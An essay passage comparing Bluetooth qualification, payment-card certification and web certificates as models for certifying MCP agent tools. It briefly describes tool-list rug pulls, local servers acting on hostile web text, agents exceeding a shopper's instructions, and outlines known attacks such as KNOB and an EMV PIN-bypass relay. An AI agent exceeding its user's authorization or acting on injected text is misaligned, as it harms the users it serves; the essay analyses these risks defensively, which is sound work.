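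A web certificate also shows that a site controls its domain name, which is much less than people want to know about a tool. A fraudulent shop can get one as easily as an honest shop. Remote MCP servers that use HTTPS already have one, but it doesn't show whether the server checks scopes or what it does with a user's email.

Public logs could be more useful, at least for remote servers. If hosts accepted a new version of a tool list only after it appeared in a log, researchers could look for suspicious changes and users could confirm that they see the same tools as everyone else. Certificate logs work well partly because domain owners know which certificates they requested and have a strong reason to look for any they didn't. A tool's developer would be the natural person to monitor its entries, but in a rug pull the developer is the attacker, so someone else would have to do it.

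Local tools have no equivalent of a certificate log. Anyone can write an MCP server for personal use, or alter a downloaded one, without publishing it or giving it a globally unique name. Browsers have a similar problem with private network addresses: 192.168.0.1 belongs to a different device in each home, so no certificate issuer can verify its owner. Chrome's new default warning excludes these addresses, which Thompson and colleagues consider acceptable because an attacker would have to be on the same network. That reasoning doesn't apply to a local MCP server, which may run with all the host's privileges and act on hostile text from any web page. A log of published packages could reveal that a downloaded server differs from the copy other people received, but it wouldn't cover servers that people write or alter themselves.

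## Bluetooth: testing as a condition of the licence

The Bluetooth Special Interest Group (SIG), the trade association behind the short-range radio technology in headphones, keyboards and cars, makes testing a condition of the right to sell a Bluetooth product. Bluetooth has no equivalent of the web browser, which can enforce rules on websites because it decides whether to connect. Bluetooth devices from different makers connect directly, and neither checks whether the other has passed any tests.

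### What the licence covers

No one can build a Bluetooth product without using some patented technology. Under Bluetooth SIG's *Bluetooth Patent/Copyright License Agreement* (2016), members license such patents to one another without royalties, but only for a "Compliant Portion" of a product. A Compliant Portion is hardware or software that must follow the specification and complete the SIG's qualification process. The maker of an unqualified headset therefore has no licence under this agreement, and a member whose patent it uses could sue.

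The SIG also owns the Bluetooth name and logo. Bluetooth SIG's *Trademark Licenses & Qualification Requirements by Product Scenario* allows only members to use them on products and requires members to qualify those products. A maker can't avoid these requirements by leaving the word "Bluetooth" off the packaging, because the patent agreement applies either way, according to Bluetooth SIG's *Do I need to be a member*.

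A company that loses its membership keeps its patent licence for existing specifications. But only members can qualify products, so its new products would fall outside the licence.

### From a feature form to a public listing

The SIG replaced its qualification rules on 1 July 2024 and has revised them twice since. The test laboratory Allion reports that the latest revision, in force since 11 May 2026, kept the core structure. Suppose a company has designed a wireless keyboard with its own Bluetooth software. Under the version in Bluetooth SIG's *Qualification Program Reference Document* (2025), it would go through these steps:

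1. The company joins the SIG, which costs nothing at the lowest level of membership, and enters the keyboard's name and model number.
2. It fills in a form that declares every Bluetooth feature in the design. The SIG's software checks that the form is consistent, for example that no feature appears without the others it depends on.
3. If the design needs testing, the software uses the form to generate a test plan.
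4. The company runs the tests. Only an accredited laboratory may test the radio and the lowest layers of the protocol, although a large company can have its own laboratory accredited. The company can test the higher layers itself, in most cases with equipment the SIG has validated.
5. It pays a fee, uploads the test reports and signs declarations that they are accurate.
6. SIG staff review the submission, usually within one business day, and add the keyboard to a public database.

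The fee is $12,000, or $6,000 for companies that pay for a higher level of membership (Bluetooth SIG, 2026). The process combines third-party testing of the radio with the maker's own declaration about much of the rest.

If a test contains an error, the SIG can waive the test for every member the error affects. The waiver works much like the "disputed" label in the MCP suite and ends once the SIG has corrected the test. The SIG can also waive a test that no equipment on the market can run.

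A company that buys a finished Bluetooth module can skip the tests by citing the number of the supplier's qualified design and declaring that it hasn't changed the Bluetooth part. Bluetooth SIG's *Quick Start Guide* (2025) puts the minimum time for qualification at ten minutes. The company may still change the product's case, packaging and any software unrelated to Bluetooth. If it changes the Bluetooth software but not the declared features, it uses its own engineering judgment to decide which tests to repeat.

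The public can see the product's name, model number and maker in the database, but only members can see the declared features and the version of the test list. A hospital buying keyboards can therefore confirm that a model is qualified but cannot tell how recent the tests were.

### Audits, suspensions and customs

To find unqualified products, the SIG reviews more than 300 member websites a month and pays a monitoring service to search online marketplaces, according to the Bluetooth SIG's *Bluetooth enforcement program*. Members also report one another. Customs officials look products up in the database and may seize any that aren't listed. The SIG has suspended more than 2,300 members.

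The timeline below comes from Bluetooth SIG's *Trademark License Enforcement Program* (2024), which the SIG updated in August 2025. The charges have been in force since March 2026.

| Time since the first notice | What the SIG does | Charge for a first failed audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to day 45 | Sends notices and asks for a plan to fix the problem | None |
| Day 46 to suspension | Sends further notices, then from day 75 asks its board to vote on suspension | $6,000 |
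| After suspension | Closes the member's accounts, removes non-compliant listings and may alert retailers | $12,000 |

For a first offence, the charges are a weak deterrent. A company that sells an unqualified keyboard, gets caught and qualifies it within 45 days pays the $12,000 fee and no penalty, the same as if it had qualified on time. Repeat offenders pay a penalty of between $2,500 and $14,500 on top of the fee. Makers probably worry more about losing a shipment at the border, where customs officials may destroy products if nobody can confirm that the maker is allowed to use the trademark.

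The SIG also audits qualified products, and some of these audits include new tests. But the 2024 policy defines a violation as skipping qualification or doing it incorrectly. If a researcher finds a security flaw in a properly qualified product, the policy gives the SIG no specific procedure for removing it.

### A specification that allowed one-byte keys

Two Bluetooth devices that want to encrypt their traffic first negotiate how many bytes of the key will be unpredictable. In 2019 the specification allowed any number from 1 to 16, a range its designers had introduced partly to cope with national restrictions on encryption. Antonioli, Tippenhauer and Rasmussen, in *The KNOB is Broken*, showed that an attacker could force the number down to 1. The name stands for Key Negotiation Of Bluetooth. In the case of a phone and a keyboard, the attack works like this:

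1. The phone proposes 16 bytes. The attacker intercepts the message and changes the number to 1.
2. The keyboard accepts 1. The attacker changes this acceptance into a proposal of 1 byte.
3. The phone concludes that the keyboard can't manage more, and accepts. The attacker blocks this last message, because the keyboard isn't expecting it.
4. Both devices now use a key with only 256 possible values. The attacker tries them all and can read whatever the user types.

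The attack works because the devices neither encrypt nor authenticate these messages. It is also hard to notice because the negotiation happens inside the Bluetooth chips, and the operating system receives only confirmation that encryption is on.

Antonioli and colleagues tested 21 devices with more than 14 different chips, including phones, laptops and headphones. Twenty accepted a one-byte key, and the other, Apple's AirPods, required at least seven bytes. The researchers simulated the attacker by modifying a phone's firmware. The Bluetooth SIG pointed out in *Key Negotiation of Bluetooth* that a real attacker would have to intercept and block radio messages within a narrow time window, and said it knew of no malicious use.

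Conformance testing couldn't have prevented this, and might have made it worse. Under the specification, the key size "may vary between 1 and 16 octets" (bytes). Antonioli and colleagues took this to mean that every device had to support the whole range. On that reading, the AirPods were the only tested product that violated the standard, so a strict test would have rejected the safest one. The specification also left it to "the application" to accept or reject a key size, but didn't define "application". In practice, chip makers accepted every size, and the applications the researchers tested never checked it.

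The SIG's account was slightly different. It said that some Bluetooth specifications did set a minimum key length, but some products failed to check it. For those products the rule was adequate, and a test that offered them a short key could have exposed the fault.

After the disclosure, the SIG changed the specification to recommend at least seven bytes, promised to add a test of this to qualification and urged makers to update existing products. Seven bytes allow 2⁵⁶ keys, or about 72 quadrillion, compared with 256 for one byte. But the AirPods already had this minimum, and Antonioli and colleagues had called it insufficient. DES, an old encryption standard, has the same number of possible keys, and people have repeatedly cracked it by trying them all.

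Bluetooth SIG's *Bluetooth Security* describes a later attack of this kind, BLUFFS, in which the attacker makes two devices use the same key each time they connect. If the key is short enough to guess, the attacker can decrypt every recorded session that used it. The SIG still recommended a minimum key length of seven bytes.

Bluetooth Low Energy, the variant used in fitness trackers and sensors, allows keys of seven to 16 bytes. *Small Leaks Sink Great Ships* (2026) includes a formal analysis that finds a KNOB attack there too, assuming an attacker who can try every eight-byte key. However, the analysis models traffic as encrypted directly with a long-term key, while real devices derive a separate key for each session. The result is therefore better evidence that the specification still permits short keys than that attackers can break today's products this way.

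Raising the minimum key length to 16 bytes would exclude legitimate products. *BlueSWAT* (2024) points out that some simple devices use short keys to save computing power, so a request for a short key isn't proof of an attack. Each message in the KNOB attack is valid on its own, so BlueSWAT monitors the sequence of messages in a connection for the attack's pattern.

### Valid and invalid messages

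A positive test sends a product correct messages and checks that it responds correctly. A test with hostile input sends messages that a well-behaved device would never send and checks that the product rejects them safely. The Bluetooth SIG uses both. For example, its test suite for the interface between a Bluetooth chip and the operating system has separate groups of tests for "valid behavior" and "invalid behavior".

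Such tests can improve security in widely used software. In May 2020, a developer proposed that Linux check for a full 16-byte key in one of its strictest security modes, citing a qualification test from the "invalid behavior" group as the reason (patch quoted in a reply by Holtmann, 2020).

A year later, another patch dealt with a key-size test that Linux couldn't pass without changes. The patch relied on a debugging setting that the tester changes by hand (exchange with Holtmann, 2021). A pass obtained that way is weak evidence of how the product behaves with its normal settings.

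Tests of invalid behaviour also cover only the mistakes that somebody thought of. Researchers can find others by fuzzing, in which a program automatically sends a device large numbers of malformed or badly timed messages. Matheus Garbelini and colleagues at the Singapore University of Technology and Design did this to Bluetooth chips, and named the two resulting sets of flaws SweynTooth and BrakTooth. Their initial disclosures reported:

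| Set of flaws | Type of Bluetooth | New flaws | Chip vendors | Product listings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SweynTooth (2020) | Low Energy | 12 | 7 | About 480 |
| BrakTooth (2021) | Classic | 16 | 11 | About 1,400 |

The researchers found the listings by searching the SIG's own database for products that used the affected chips. They didn't test every product, and one listing can cover several models, so the number of listings is not the number of vulnerable devices. The listings still show how far a fault can spread when many companies cite the same qualified design.

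One SweynTooth flaw involved the field that gives a message's length. If a chip doesn't check that number, an attacker can send a false one and make the chip write beyond the memory it set aside. Most of the SweynTooth and BrakTooth flaws let somebody within radio range crash or freeze a device. A few were more serious, including one in BrakTooth that let an attacker run code on the chip.

These attacks exploited faults in how chips implemented the specification, whereas KNOB exploited a weak rule in the specification itself. Better tests could have caught these faults, as they could have caught the gaps that Sun and colleagues found in the MCP SDKs.

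Fuzzing is awkward for certification because two runs may send different messages, so an unchanged product could fail one run and pass the next. But once somebody has found a flaw, a certifier can turn the message that triggers it into a fixed test. Tarlogic's *Minimum encryption key size* describes such a test for KNOB, in which the tester offers a device a one-byte key and checks its response. A suite that adds a test for each published flaw will always lag behind attackers, though it should stop old flaws from returning in new products.

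### Old designs in new products

A new test helps only if somebody runs it. Products that had already qualified kept their status when the rules changed in 2024, according to Bluetooth SIG's *What do I need to know about the new Qualification Program* (2024). The SIG also dropped a requirement to reassess components every three years. The chip maker Texas Instruments tells customers they don't have to run updated tests when they cite one of its existing designs, but recommends citing the most recent one.

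A company could therefore launch a speaker today with a design that qualified before the SIG added the KNOB test, provided the SIG hasn't withdrawn the specification the design follows. Once a specification is withdrawn, makers must update or remove the affected part of the design before they can qualify a new product using that design. Withdrawal doesn't fix speakers already in people's homes, some of which may have no way to install new software.

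BlueSWAT concluded in 2024 that most devices were still vulnerable to KNOB over Bluetooth Low Energy. According to the paper, this is because only a change to the specification can remove an attack that follows the specification, and such changes are slow to reach products.

New devices give old ones some protection against KNOB because, according to the SIG, the attack fails if either device refuses short keys. Suppose that 90% of phones have the fix but only 20% of headsets do. If phones and headsets pair at random, the attack works on 10% × 80% = 8% of pairs. Fixing a few popular phone models therefore protects many headsets. Patching one device doesn't protect the other against SweynTooth or BrakTooth, because the attacker sends the malformed message directly to the vulnerable device.

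Agent tools have faults of both kinds. A host that checks the issuer in a login reply protects its users from the login attack described earlier, whichever servers they connect to. But if a server accepts tokens issued for other servers, updating the hosts won't stop an attacker who writes their own client.

### How much of the interoperability comes from qualification

The SIG credits qualification with making products work together. This is plausible because the tests cover the features that two devices must share, and a company that adds a new type of feature may also have to run specific interoperability tests.

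However, makers already have a strong reason to ensure their devices work together, because customers return headphones that won't connect to their phones. Browser makers reached a 95% score on their shared tests without any certification. The SIG's enforcement figures don't show whether Bluetooth devices work together because of the required testing or because of this commercial incentive, since they count companies that skipped the process rather than faults the tests caught.

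Makers must keep their test logs until at least a year after they stop selling a product, and those logs might show how often a design failed a required test before its developers fixed it. Researchers could also compare how often products pass the required tests with how often they pass the interoperability tests that the SIG recommends but doesn't require. If commercial pressure were enough, the two rates should be about the same. The SIG designed the optional tests for situations that the specification doesn't directly address, which suggests that following the specification doesn't always make two products work together.

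Qualification creates work for companies that use open-source software. Danis (2026) reports in *Simplifying Bluetooth qualification for Linux/BlueZ* that information about which versions of Linux and its Bluetooth software, BlueZ, could pass which tests was scattered or missing, so each company had to work out the same answers again. Danis's employer, Collabora, which sells help with qualification, has now added instructions for more than 15 types of Bluetooth feature to BlueZ. The MCP project avoids some of this duplication by testing its SDKs centrally and publishing the results.

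### What an open protocol could copy

Whoever controls a protocol that anyone may implement can't use patents in this way, and nobody can stop an MCP server at a border. Whoever controls MCP's name could reserve a mark for tested products, but a mark works only if someone looks for it. Shoppers may look for the Bluetooth logo on a box, but a developer who copies a server's address into a settings file may never see a logo. A host or an employer would probably have to require the mark.

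Bluetooth's fees would also be too high. A $12,000 fee for each of the 41,924 servers in Arcade's survey would total about $503 million, and many developers give their servers away.

The rule about citing an existing design could lower that cost, because most of those servers use one of three frameworks and could cite their framework's test results. The rule suits Bluetooth because a keyboard maker can buy the whole Bluetooth part ready-made and leave it unchanged. But the developer of an MCP server writes its scopes, so if the mail server from the earlier example cited only its framework's results, nobody would have checked whether a read-only token could delete messages.

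The feature form would be easier to adopt. Like the published scope map suggested earlier, it would give a program the information it needs to generate the tests. A mark for agent tools could then let developers rely on the SDK's message tests but require them to run the token and scope tests on the finished server.

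## Payment cards: laboratory approval, audits and liability

The card industry already divides the work roughly this way. A laboratory tests the terminal on a shop's counter, and the shop then has to show that it protects the card data it handles. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard also use their contracts to set which company pays when a criminal copies a card, a tool the Bluetooth SIG lacks.

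### Approving the terminal and assessing the shop

EMV, the standard for chip cards, is named after its founders, Europay, Mastercard and Visa. EMVCo, which the card networks own, maintains the standard and approves products that follow it. Terminal approval has two levels, according to EMVCo (2025). Level 1 includes tests of how close a contactless card must be for the exchange to work, and Level 2 checks the terminal's software against the specifications.

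EMVCo's *Acceptance Device* describes a process in which the maker hires a recognised laboratory to test the product and asks it to send the report to EMVCo. If the results are good enough and the maker has paid EMVCo's fee, EMVCo issues a Letter of Approval. The laboratory charges separately for its work.

Each letter covers a precise configuration, so a buyer can see exactly what passed. For example, EMVCo (2026) approved a Verifone product in a letter that lists the version of the payment software, the terminal and operating system the laboratory used, and a renewal date in September 2029.

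Terminals that accept a PIN need a second approval, from the PCI Security Standards Council, which Visa, Mastercard and three other networks founded. Laboratories test whether a thief could extract the PIN from the device. The council reviews the laboratories' reports for quality but does not confirm the findings or do any testing, according to its *PCI Recognized Laboratories*. It charges $4,000 to submit a new device and $2,000 to list it, according to its *PCI SSC Programs Fee Schedule*. Approvals expire, but each network decides whether shops may keep using a device whose approval has expired.

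The third approval, for organizations, is based on the PCI Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which applies to every shop, bank and service provider that handles card data. Its 12 main requirements range from encryption to staff policies. The checks depend on the size of the business, according to *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020). A merchant with more than six million card transactions a year needs an on-site audit by a qualified assessor. One with fewer than a million fills in a questionnaire and has a scanning company probe its website from outside.

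| | EMVCo approval | PIN terminal approval | PCI DSS assessment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Cards and terminals | Protection of the PIN | Organizations that handle card data |
| Who tests | A recognised laboratory | A recognised laboratory | The organization itself, a scanning company and, for the largest, an on-site assessor |
| Who pays | The maker | Mostly the maker | The organization |
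| Who decides | EMVCo | The PCI Council for the listing, each network for continued use | The shop's bank, or the networks if the organization is a bank |
| Cost of failure | No letter, and a smaller market | No listing, and a smaller market | Possible fines, or loss of the account that receives card payments |

### From the network to the shop

A card network admits banks as members on condition that they follow its rules. Some of these banks issue cards to shoppers. Others hold the accounts in which shops receive card payments. The network usually has no direct contract with a shop, so these banks pass its rules on through their own contracts with shops.

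According to Rahaman and colleagues, a shop has to send compliance reports to its bank to keep its account, and the bank has to report to the card networks to keep its membership. If criminals steal card data from a shop that broke the rules, the network may fine the shop's bank, which can recover the money from the shop under their contract. The PCI Security Standards Council writes the standards and approves the assessors, but it has said it is not involved in enforcing compliance.

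US federal law doesn't require PCI DSS, although some state laws refer to it. The system depends on most shops needing to take cards. The bank that could close a shop's card account also earns money from it, so the threat of closure is probably more credible against a small shop than against a national chain.

### Who pays for a copied card

Suppose a criminal copies the magnetic stripe of Ana's card onto a blank card and uses it to buy a $500 television. Ana gets her money back, so one of the companies involved in the payment has to bear the loss.

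Until October 2015, that was normally Ana's bank. The networks then changed their US rules so that the loss fell on the shop's side if Ana's card had a chip and the shop's terminal couldn't read it:

| Ana's card | Shop's terminal | Who bears the $500 before the shift | Who bears it after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip | Stripe only | Ana's bank | The shop, through its bank |
| Chip | Reads chips | Ana's bank | Ana's bank |
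| Stripe only | Either kind | Ana's bank | Ana's bank |

A magnetic stripe contains the same data every time, so a copy works as well as the original. Chip cards are much harder to counterfeit because the chip produces a new cryptographic code for each purchase.

Suppose the shop gets ten fraudulent purchases a year, all made with copies of chip cards, for a total loss of $5,000. A chip terminal costs $1,000 and would prevent 80% of the fraud. Before the liability shift, buying the terminal would have saved the cardholders' banks $4,000 a year and the shop nothing. After the shift, the shop bears the full $5,000 in annual fraud losses unless it buys the terminal, in which case the banks bear the remaining $1,000.

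This works without anyone inspecting the shop. The payment record shows whether the terminal read a chip, so the banks can settle most cases without arguing about whose security was worse. The shop decides for itself whether the terminal is worth buying.

The shift still depended on certification, because banks required shops to certify their chip readers before switching them on. In March 2016, about four out of five US merchants hadn't done so, mainly because of a backlog. Some joined a lawsuit claiming that their fraud bills had soared while they waited. That July, Visa temporarily stopped banks from charging merchants for counterfeit purchases under $25. A liability rule can be unfair if the party that has to pay can't get the approval that would protect it.

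### What happened to fraud after 2015

Counterfeit fraud fell sharply at shops that began accepting chip cards. Visa's *Chip technology helped reduce counterfeit fraud by 80 percent* (2019) gives that figure for shops that had fully switched to chips, comparing the third quarter of 2018 with the same quarter of 2015, just before the liability shift. The payments news site PYMNTS reports a 48% fall across all US merchants, including those without chip readers.

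Some of the fraud may have moved to shops that hadn't upgraded. *Chip Cards Reduce Fraud for Some Retailers*, from the convenience-store trade association NACS, reports Visa's figures for retailers with a lot of fraud at the end of 2015. Fraud fell significantly at five that had switched to chips and rose 11.4% at five that hadn't. This is what one would expect if criminals looked for easier shops, but ten retailers are too few to establish that they did.

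The national figures don't show whether fraud rose at shops that didn't read chips, either. If the chip-reading shops originally had 60% of the fraud, an 80% fall there would account for the whole 48% national fall (0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48), and fraud elsewhere would have stayed the same. If they originally had more than 60%, fraud elsewhere must have risen.

The chip also gives no protection when a shopper types a card number into a website. A thief who can't make a working copy of a card can still use its number online, and fraud did shift online. Visa's figures cover only counterfeit cards in physical shops, so they overstate how far the chip reduced card fraud as a whole. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) describes how attackers increasingly tamper with the scripts on payment pages to copy card details as shoppers enter them.

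### Attacks on approved terminals

Laboratory approval has not kept all terminals safe. In 2008, Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge examined two PIN terminals that were common in British shops and had passed security evaluations under earlier schemes. They found that a criminal could use a tool as simple as a paper clip to reach the connection between terminal and card, and record the card's details and the PIN. The maker of a terminal chose and paid the laboratory, which gave the laboratory little reason to look hard for faults.

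Those terminals failed to protect data that the evaluation was supposed to cover, but a terminal can also follow the specification and still be unsafe. In *The EMV Standard*, Basin, Sasse and Toro-Pozo (2020) built a formal model of EMV and searched it for ways to break the standard's security properties, much as Zheng and colleagues did with agent protocols. They found that Visa's contactless protocol didn't protect the message about how the shopper had proved their identity.

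A thief with a stolen card could exploit this with two phones, one held against the card and the other against the terminal. The phones relay the messages between the card and the terminal but change one of them, so that the terminal accepts the purchase without a PIN, as it would if the shopper had unlocked a phone with a fingerprint or passcode. Basin and colleagues did this on real terminals, with purchases large enough that a PIN is normally required.

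The terminal can't detect the change because the card doesn't protect that part of the message cryptographically. A terminal can't fail a Level 2 test for this if it processes the message as the specification requires. As with the one-byte Bluetooth keys, the specification has to change before testing can catch the problem.

### A flawed shop that passed its scans

Rahaman and colleagues tested the scanning companies by building an online shop full of deliberate faults. They started with 35, of which 29 were detectable from outside. The other six concerned stored data, such as passwords kept in readable form. For each scanning service, they went through the same steps:

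1. They put the shop online with every fault switched on and ordered a scan.
2. They read the report and fixed only the faults that the company said they had to fix.
3. They ordered another scan and repeated this until the shop passed.
4. They counted the faults that were still there.

They tested six services in this way, four of them approved by the PCI Council:

| Service | Price a year | Faults detected, out of 29 | Faults left when the shop passed |
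| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved | $2,190 | 21 | 7 |
| Approved | $250 | 16 | 15 |
| Two approved services with the same technology | $2,995 and $495 | 17 | 18 |
| Not approved | $236 | 16 | 20 |
| Not approved | $804 | 7 | 25 |

Price was a poor guide to quality. The most expensive service left more faults than the $250 one, and another company sold scans using the same technology for a sixth of the price.

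Some of the failures were technical. None of the six scanners noticed that the shop sent customers' login details without encryption, and none found where an attacker could insert database commands into a login form, even though the shop received between 23,912 and 147,038 requests in each initial scan for which the researchers give a figure. Such faults are hard to find from outside without disrupting a live shop.

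Other failures look more like leniency. All six services detected that anyone on the internet could reach the shop's database, an automatic failure under the council's guidelines, but four passed the shop anyway. Rahaman and colleagues point out that a scanning company might earn more by being less strict, because merchants who keep failing may switch to a competitor. The experiment can't prove that this was the reason, but better scanning technology wouldn't have helped, because the scanners had already found the fault.

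The scanning service that found the most faults also wrongly flagged the way the shop switched between currencies. The researchers had to change harmless code before the service would pass the shop. A merchant faced with this might well prefer a less thorough scanner.

The researchers then ran 17 gentler checks on 1,203 real websites that took card payments. They found that 86% of the sites had at least one fault that should have prevented compliance. Much of this figure comes from one check, which found that 63% of sites loaded scripts from elsewhere without verifying that nobody had altered them. Even without that check, at least 43% of sites would have failed, because they had two or more disqualifying faults. The researchers didn't see the sites' certificates. They assumed that most sites had passed a scan because banks require one, but some banks may not have been checking.

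In response, the PCI Council sent the paper to the companies that test scanners for approval. It told the researchers that it keeps changing the tests to stop scanners from gaming them, and that it warns or removes scanners after customers complain. Complaints seem an unreliable way to find lenient scanners, since a merchant who passes too easily has little reason to complain.

### Target's certificate

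The US retailer Target passed a full PCI DSS assessment shortly before one of the largest card thefts of its time. Its chief financial officer, John Mulligan, said the assessor Trustwave certified it as compliant on 20 September 2013. Attackers reportedly entered its network 53 days later.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the theft from public reports. The attackers stole the login of a refrigeration contractor, which had remote access to Target's network for billing, contracts and project management. From there they reached the cash registers and installed software that copied the details of about 40 million cards. Target's security software raised several alarms, but staff didn't act on them. Consultants whom Target hired days after the theft found that nothing inside the network would have stopped an intruder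 from reaching every register in every store, according to a confidential report obtained by KrebsOnSecurity (2015).

Target (2014) expected gross costs of $148 million from the theft in a single quarter, of which insurance would cover $38 million. The $148 million included an estimate of claims by the card networks and others.

How much Target owed the card networks depended partly on whether it had been compliant. Target said in a regulatory filing that it expected the networks' investigator to conclude that it hadn't been, even though Trustwave had certified it. A certificate therefore didn't guarantee protection against a claim. Star Tribune's *Target expects challenge from card companies over data breach* (2014) explains that banks and card companies decide such questions case by case under private contracts and keep the fines and the reasons for them secret, so outsiders couldn't learn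 much from the outcome.

### Were the breached companies compliant?

Defenders of PCI DSS reply that a certified company may have stopped following the rules before it was attacked. Soon after the Target theft, the PCI Council's Bob Russo said nothing so far indicated a shortcoming in the standards, though the investigation was still under way, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *The Perfect Target*. Verizon, which assesses companies and investigates breaches, has stronger evidence. By 2017, it had found that no company whose card breach it investigated was fully compliant when it was breached, Information Security Buzz reports.

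Companies do drift out of compliance. Verizon checks many of its clients some months before their annual assessment, when they have had less time to prepare. In 2016, 55.4% met every requirement at this check. Verizon's 2018 report put the share at 52.5%, and its 2020 report at 27.9%. The 2024 report says only that fewer than half sustained compliance over the lifetime of the previous version of the standard, in force from 2019 to early 2024.

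These figures exaggerate how widely organizations ignored the standard. In 2023, for example, 41.3% of organizations failed the requirement for secure configuration, but only 5.8% of its individual controls were missing. An organization that misses a single control counts as non-compliant. The sample also seems small, since the 2023 percentages fit a group of about 63 organizations, each accounting for 1.6 percentage points.

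The same strictness weakens the defence. If between half and three-quarters of companies have some lapse at any given moment, an investigator who searches a breached company thoroughly will usually find one, whether or not it contributed to the theft. Unlike the assessor, the investigator also knows how the attackers got in.

Only 8.4% of breached organizations had met the requirement to track and monitor access, according to eWeek's account of Verizon's 2018 report. At least 52.5% of the companies Verizon assessed for that report had met it, since that many met every requirement. The two groups probably differ in other ways, and investigators look harder than assessors, but the gap is so large that monitoring probably helps. Following the standard may therefore make theft less likely, as its defenders claim.

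However, a bank wants to know whether the shop is protecting card data today, and the defence concedes that a certificate from a few months ago can't show this. To find out how much a recent pass is worth, researchers would need to compare later breaches at companies that passed with those at companies that failed. Verizon's finding can't provide that comparison because it covers only companies that had already lost data.

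### Certifying need to know

Requirement 7 of PCI DSS is its version of least privilege. Organizations must restrict access to card data by business "need to know". They must write down what access each job requires, approve each person's access and refuse everything else by default, as in Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

An on-site assessor examines system settings and interviews staff. To check that access is limited to those who need to know, the assessor compares the permissions on a sample of accounts with the written roles and asks managers why people have the access they do. Suppose a shop's policy says that refund clerks need to see only the last four digits of a card number. If a clerk's screen shows the full number, the shop has broken its own rule. The same screen would be acceptable if the policy said that clerks need the full number, unless the assessor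 challenged the policy.

The organization defines the needed set, N, in writing, and the assessor checks whether the granted set, G, goes beyond it. An MCP server test can't make this comparison because it has no written N. An experienced assessor may also recognise that a role is too broad. But a clerk's duties may stay the same for a year, whereas an agent's change with each request. A company could write roles for its agents too, such as one that may read invoices but not pay them. The assessor could check those limits, but not whether a particular request needed everything they allow.

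Target's contractor shows another gap. Its job required access to billing and project pages, so an assessor might have found nothing excessive in its account's permissions. But the network let someone using that account reach the registers. The Senate report names the rules on access control and two-step login as the most relevant parts of PCI DSS, and adds that the contractor's billing system wasn't technically related to the payment system. To find the fault, an assessor would have had to test what someone could reach from the account, including through systems that seemed outside the assessment.

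Most merchants never have an on-site assessor. Rahaman and colleagues examined the 340-question self-assessment for merchants who store card data. A scanner could verify only 31 of the answers, or about 9%, and none of the 271 about company policies or the capabilities of applications. The evidence that a small shop limits access to card data to people who need it is largely the shop's own statement, and the researchers found no direct legal penalty for answering untruthfully.

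### Agents that spend money

The card networks are extending their rules to AI agents that shop for people. Mastercard announced in 2025 that agents would have to register before they could pay through its Agent Pay programme. *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that by September 2026, Visa and Mastercard had both released products for managing the risks of such agents and were working with the payment company Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol. *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group* (Adams, 2026) reports that in August the two networks joined about two dozen companies in a group that aims to standardise how agents get authorisation.

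The rules for agent payments are much less settled than those for terminals. In November, PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) described the networks as still competing to control the rules for authentication and authorization. Registration can establish which company runs an agent, but it isn't equivalent to a Letter of Approval, which requires a laboratory to test a named version against a common specification.

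The networks can also limit what an agent does with a card, whether or not anyone has tested the agent. PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Put Tokens in Charge of AI Commerce* (2026) describes how they use payment tokens, which stand in for the real card number. A token can be more restricted than the card. If Ana asks an agent to buy a Friday train ticket for no more than $80, a token could be valid for one purchase of up to $80 from the rail company. The network would then refuse a charge for a $500 television without needing to know what Ana asked for.

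But if the agent buys a $75 ticket for Saturday, the payment is within every limit. The bank is in the same position as the mail server that received an archive request from Ben's assistant. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that speakers at a banking conference discussed this problem, in which a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized.

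That also makes it harder to decide who should pay. The liability shift of 2015 worked because the payment record showed whether the terminal had read a chip. A similar rule for purchasing agents, or for agent tools in general, would need a reliable record of what the user asked for. Many shoppers still want to approve each purchase themselves, according to *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026). If the approval page named the train and the date, and Ana read it before clicking, her click would give the bank such a record.

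## Who can grant, refuse and withdraw approval of agent tools

Nobody has as much power over MCP servers as a card network, which can cut off a shop through the shop's bank, or a browser maker, which can block a website for most of its visitors. A foundation looks after the protocol's name and registry, AI companies run directories of tools, employers decide what their staff may connect, and governments set conditions for what they buy or allow on the market. If one of these turns a developer away, the developer can usually still reach users through another.

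### The foundation's name, tiers and registry

Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 to keep the protocol independent of any one vendor, according to Model Context Protocol (2025). The foundation reported that by the following February it had 146 members and a board chair from Amazon's cloud business (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). In *AGNTCon + MCPCon 2026*, a report on the foundation's San Jose conference, McDaniel put the membership at 305.

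The foundation's strongest unused power is probably control over the MCP name. mcp.directory's *MCP Foundation 2026* explains that the "MCP" marks now fall under the trademark policy of LF Projects, a Linux Foundation company. The owner of the marks could reserve a phrase such as "MCP Certified" for tested products and stop other companies from using it. Unlike Bluetooth's owners, it couldn't withhold the protocol, because an open-source licence covers the code and specification.

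The project already withholds one label, the SDK tier. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)* records that an official audit in August 2026 kept the PHP SDK in Tier 3. The SDK's server passed all 67 applicable tests, but its client passed only 10 of 50, with 38 of the failures in login and authorization. Fixing those 38 would raise the client's score to 96%, above the 80% that Tier 2 requires, though the SDK would also need a stable release. Anyone can still build a host with it while it is in Tier 3. The working group that assigns tiers can also add or retire official SDKs, according to Model Context Protocol, but a retired SDK would presumably remain available to copy.

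The official registry has much looser rules. A publisher has to prove control of the GitHub account or web domain that appears in the server's name, according to Model Context Protocol. Under the moderation policy as of May 2026, the maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work. Model Context Protocol lists "Servers with security vulnerabilities" among the things they won't remove. The mail server from the earlier example could therefore keep its entry even if it let a read-only token delete messages.

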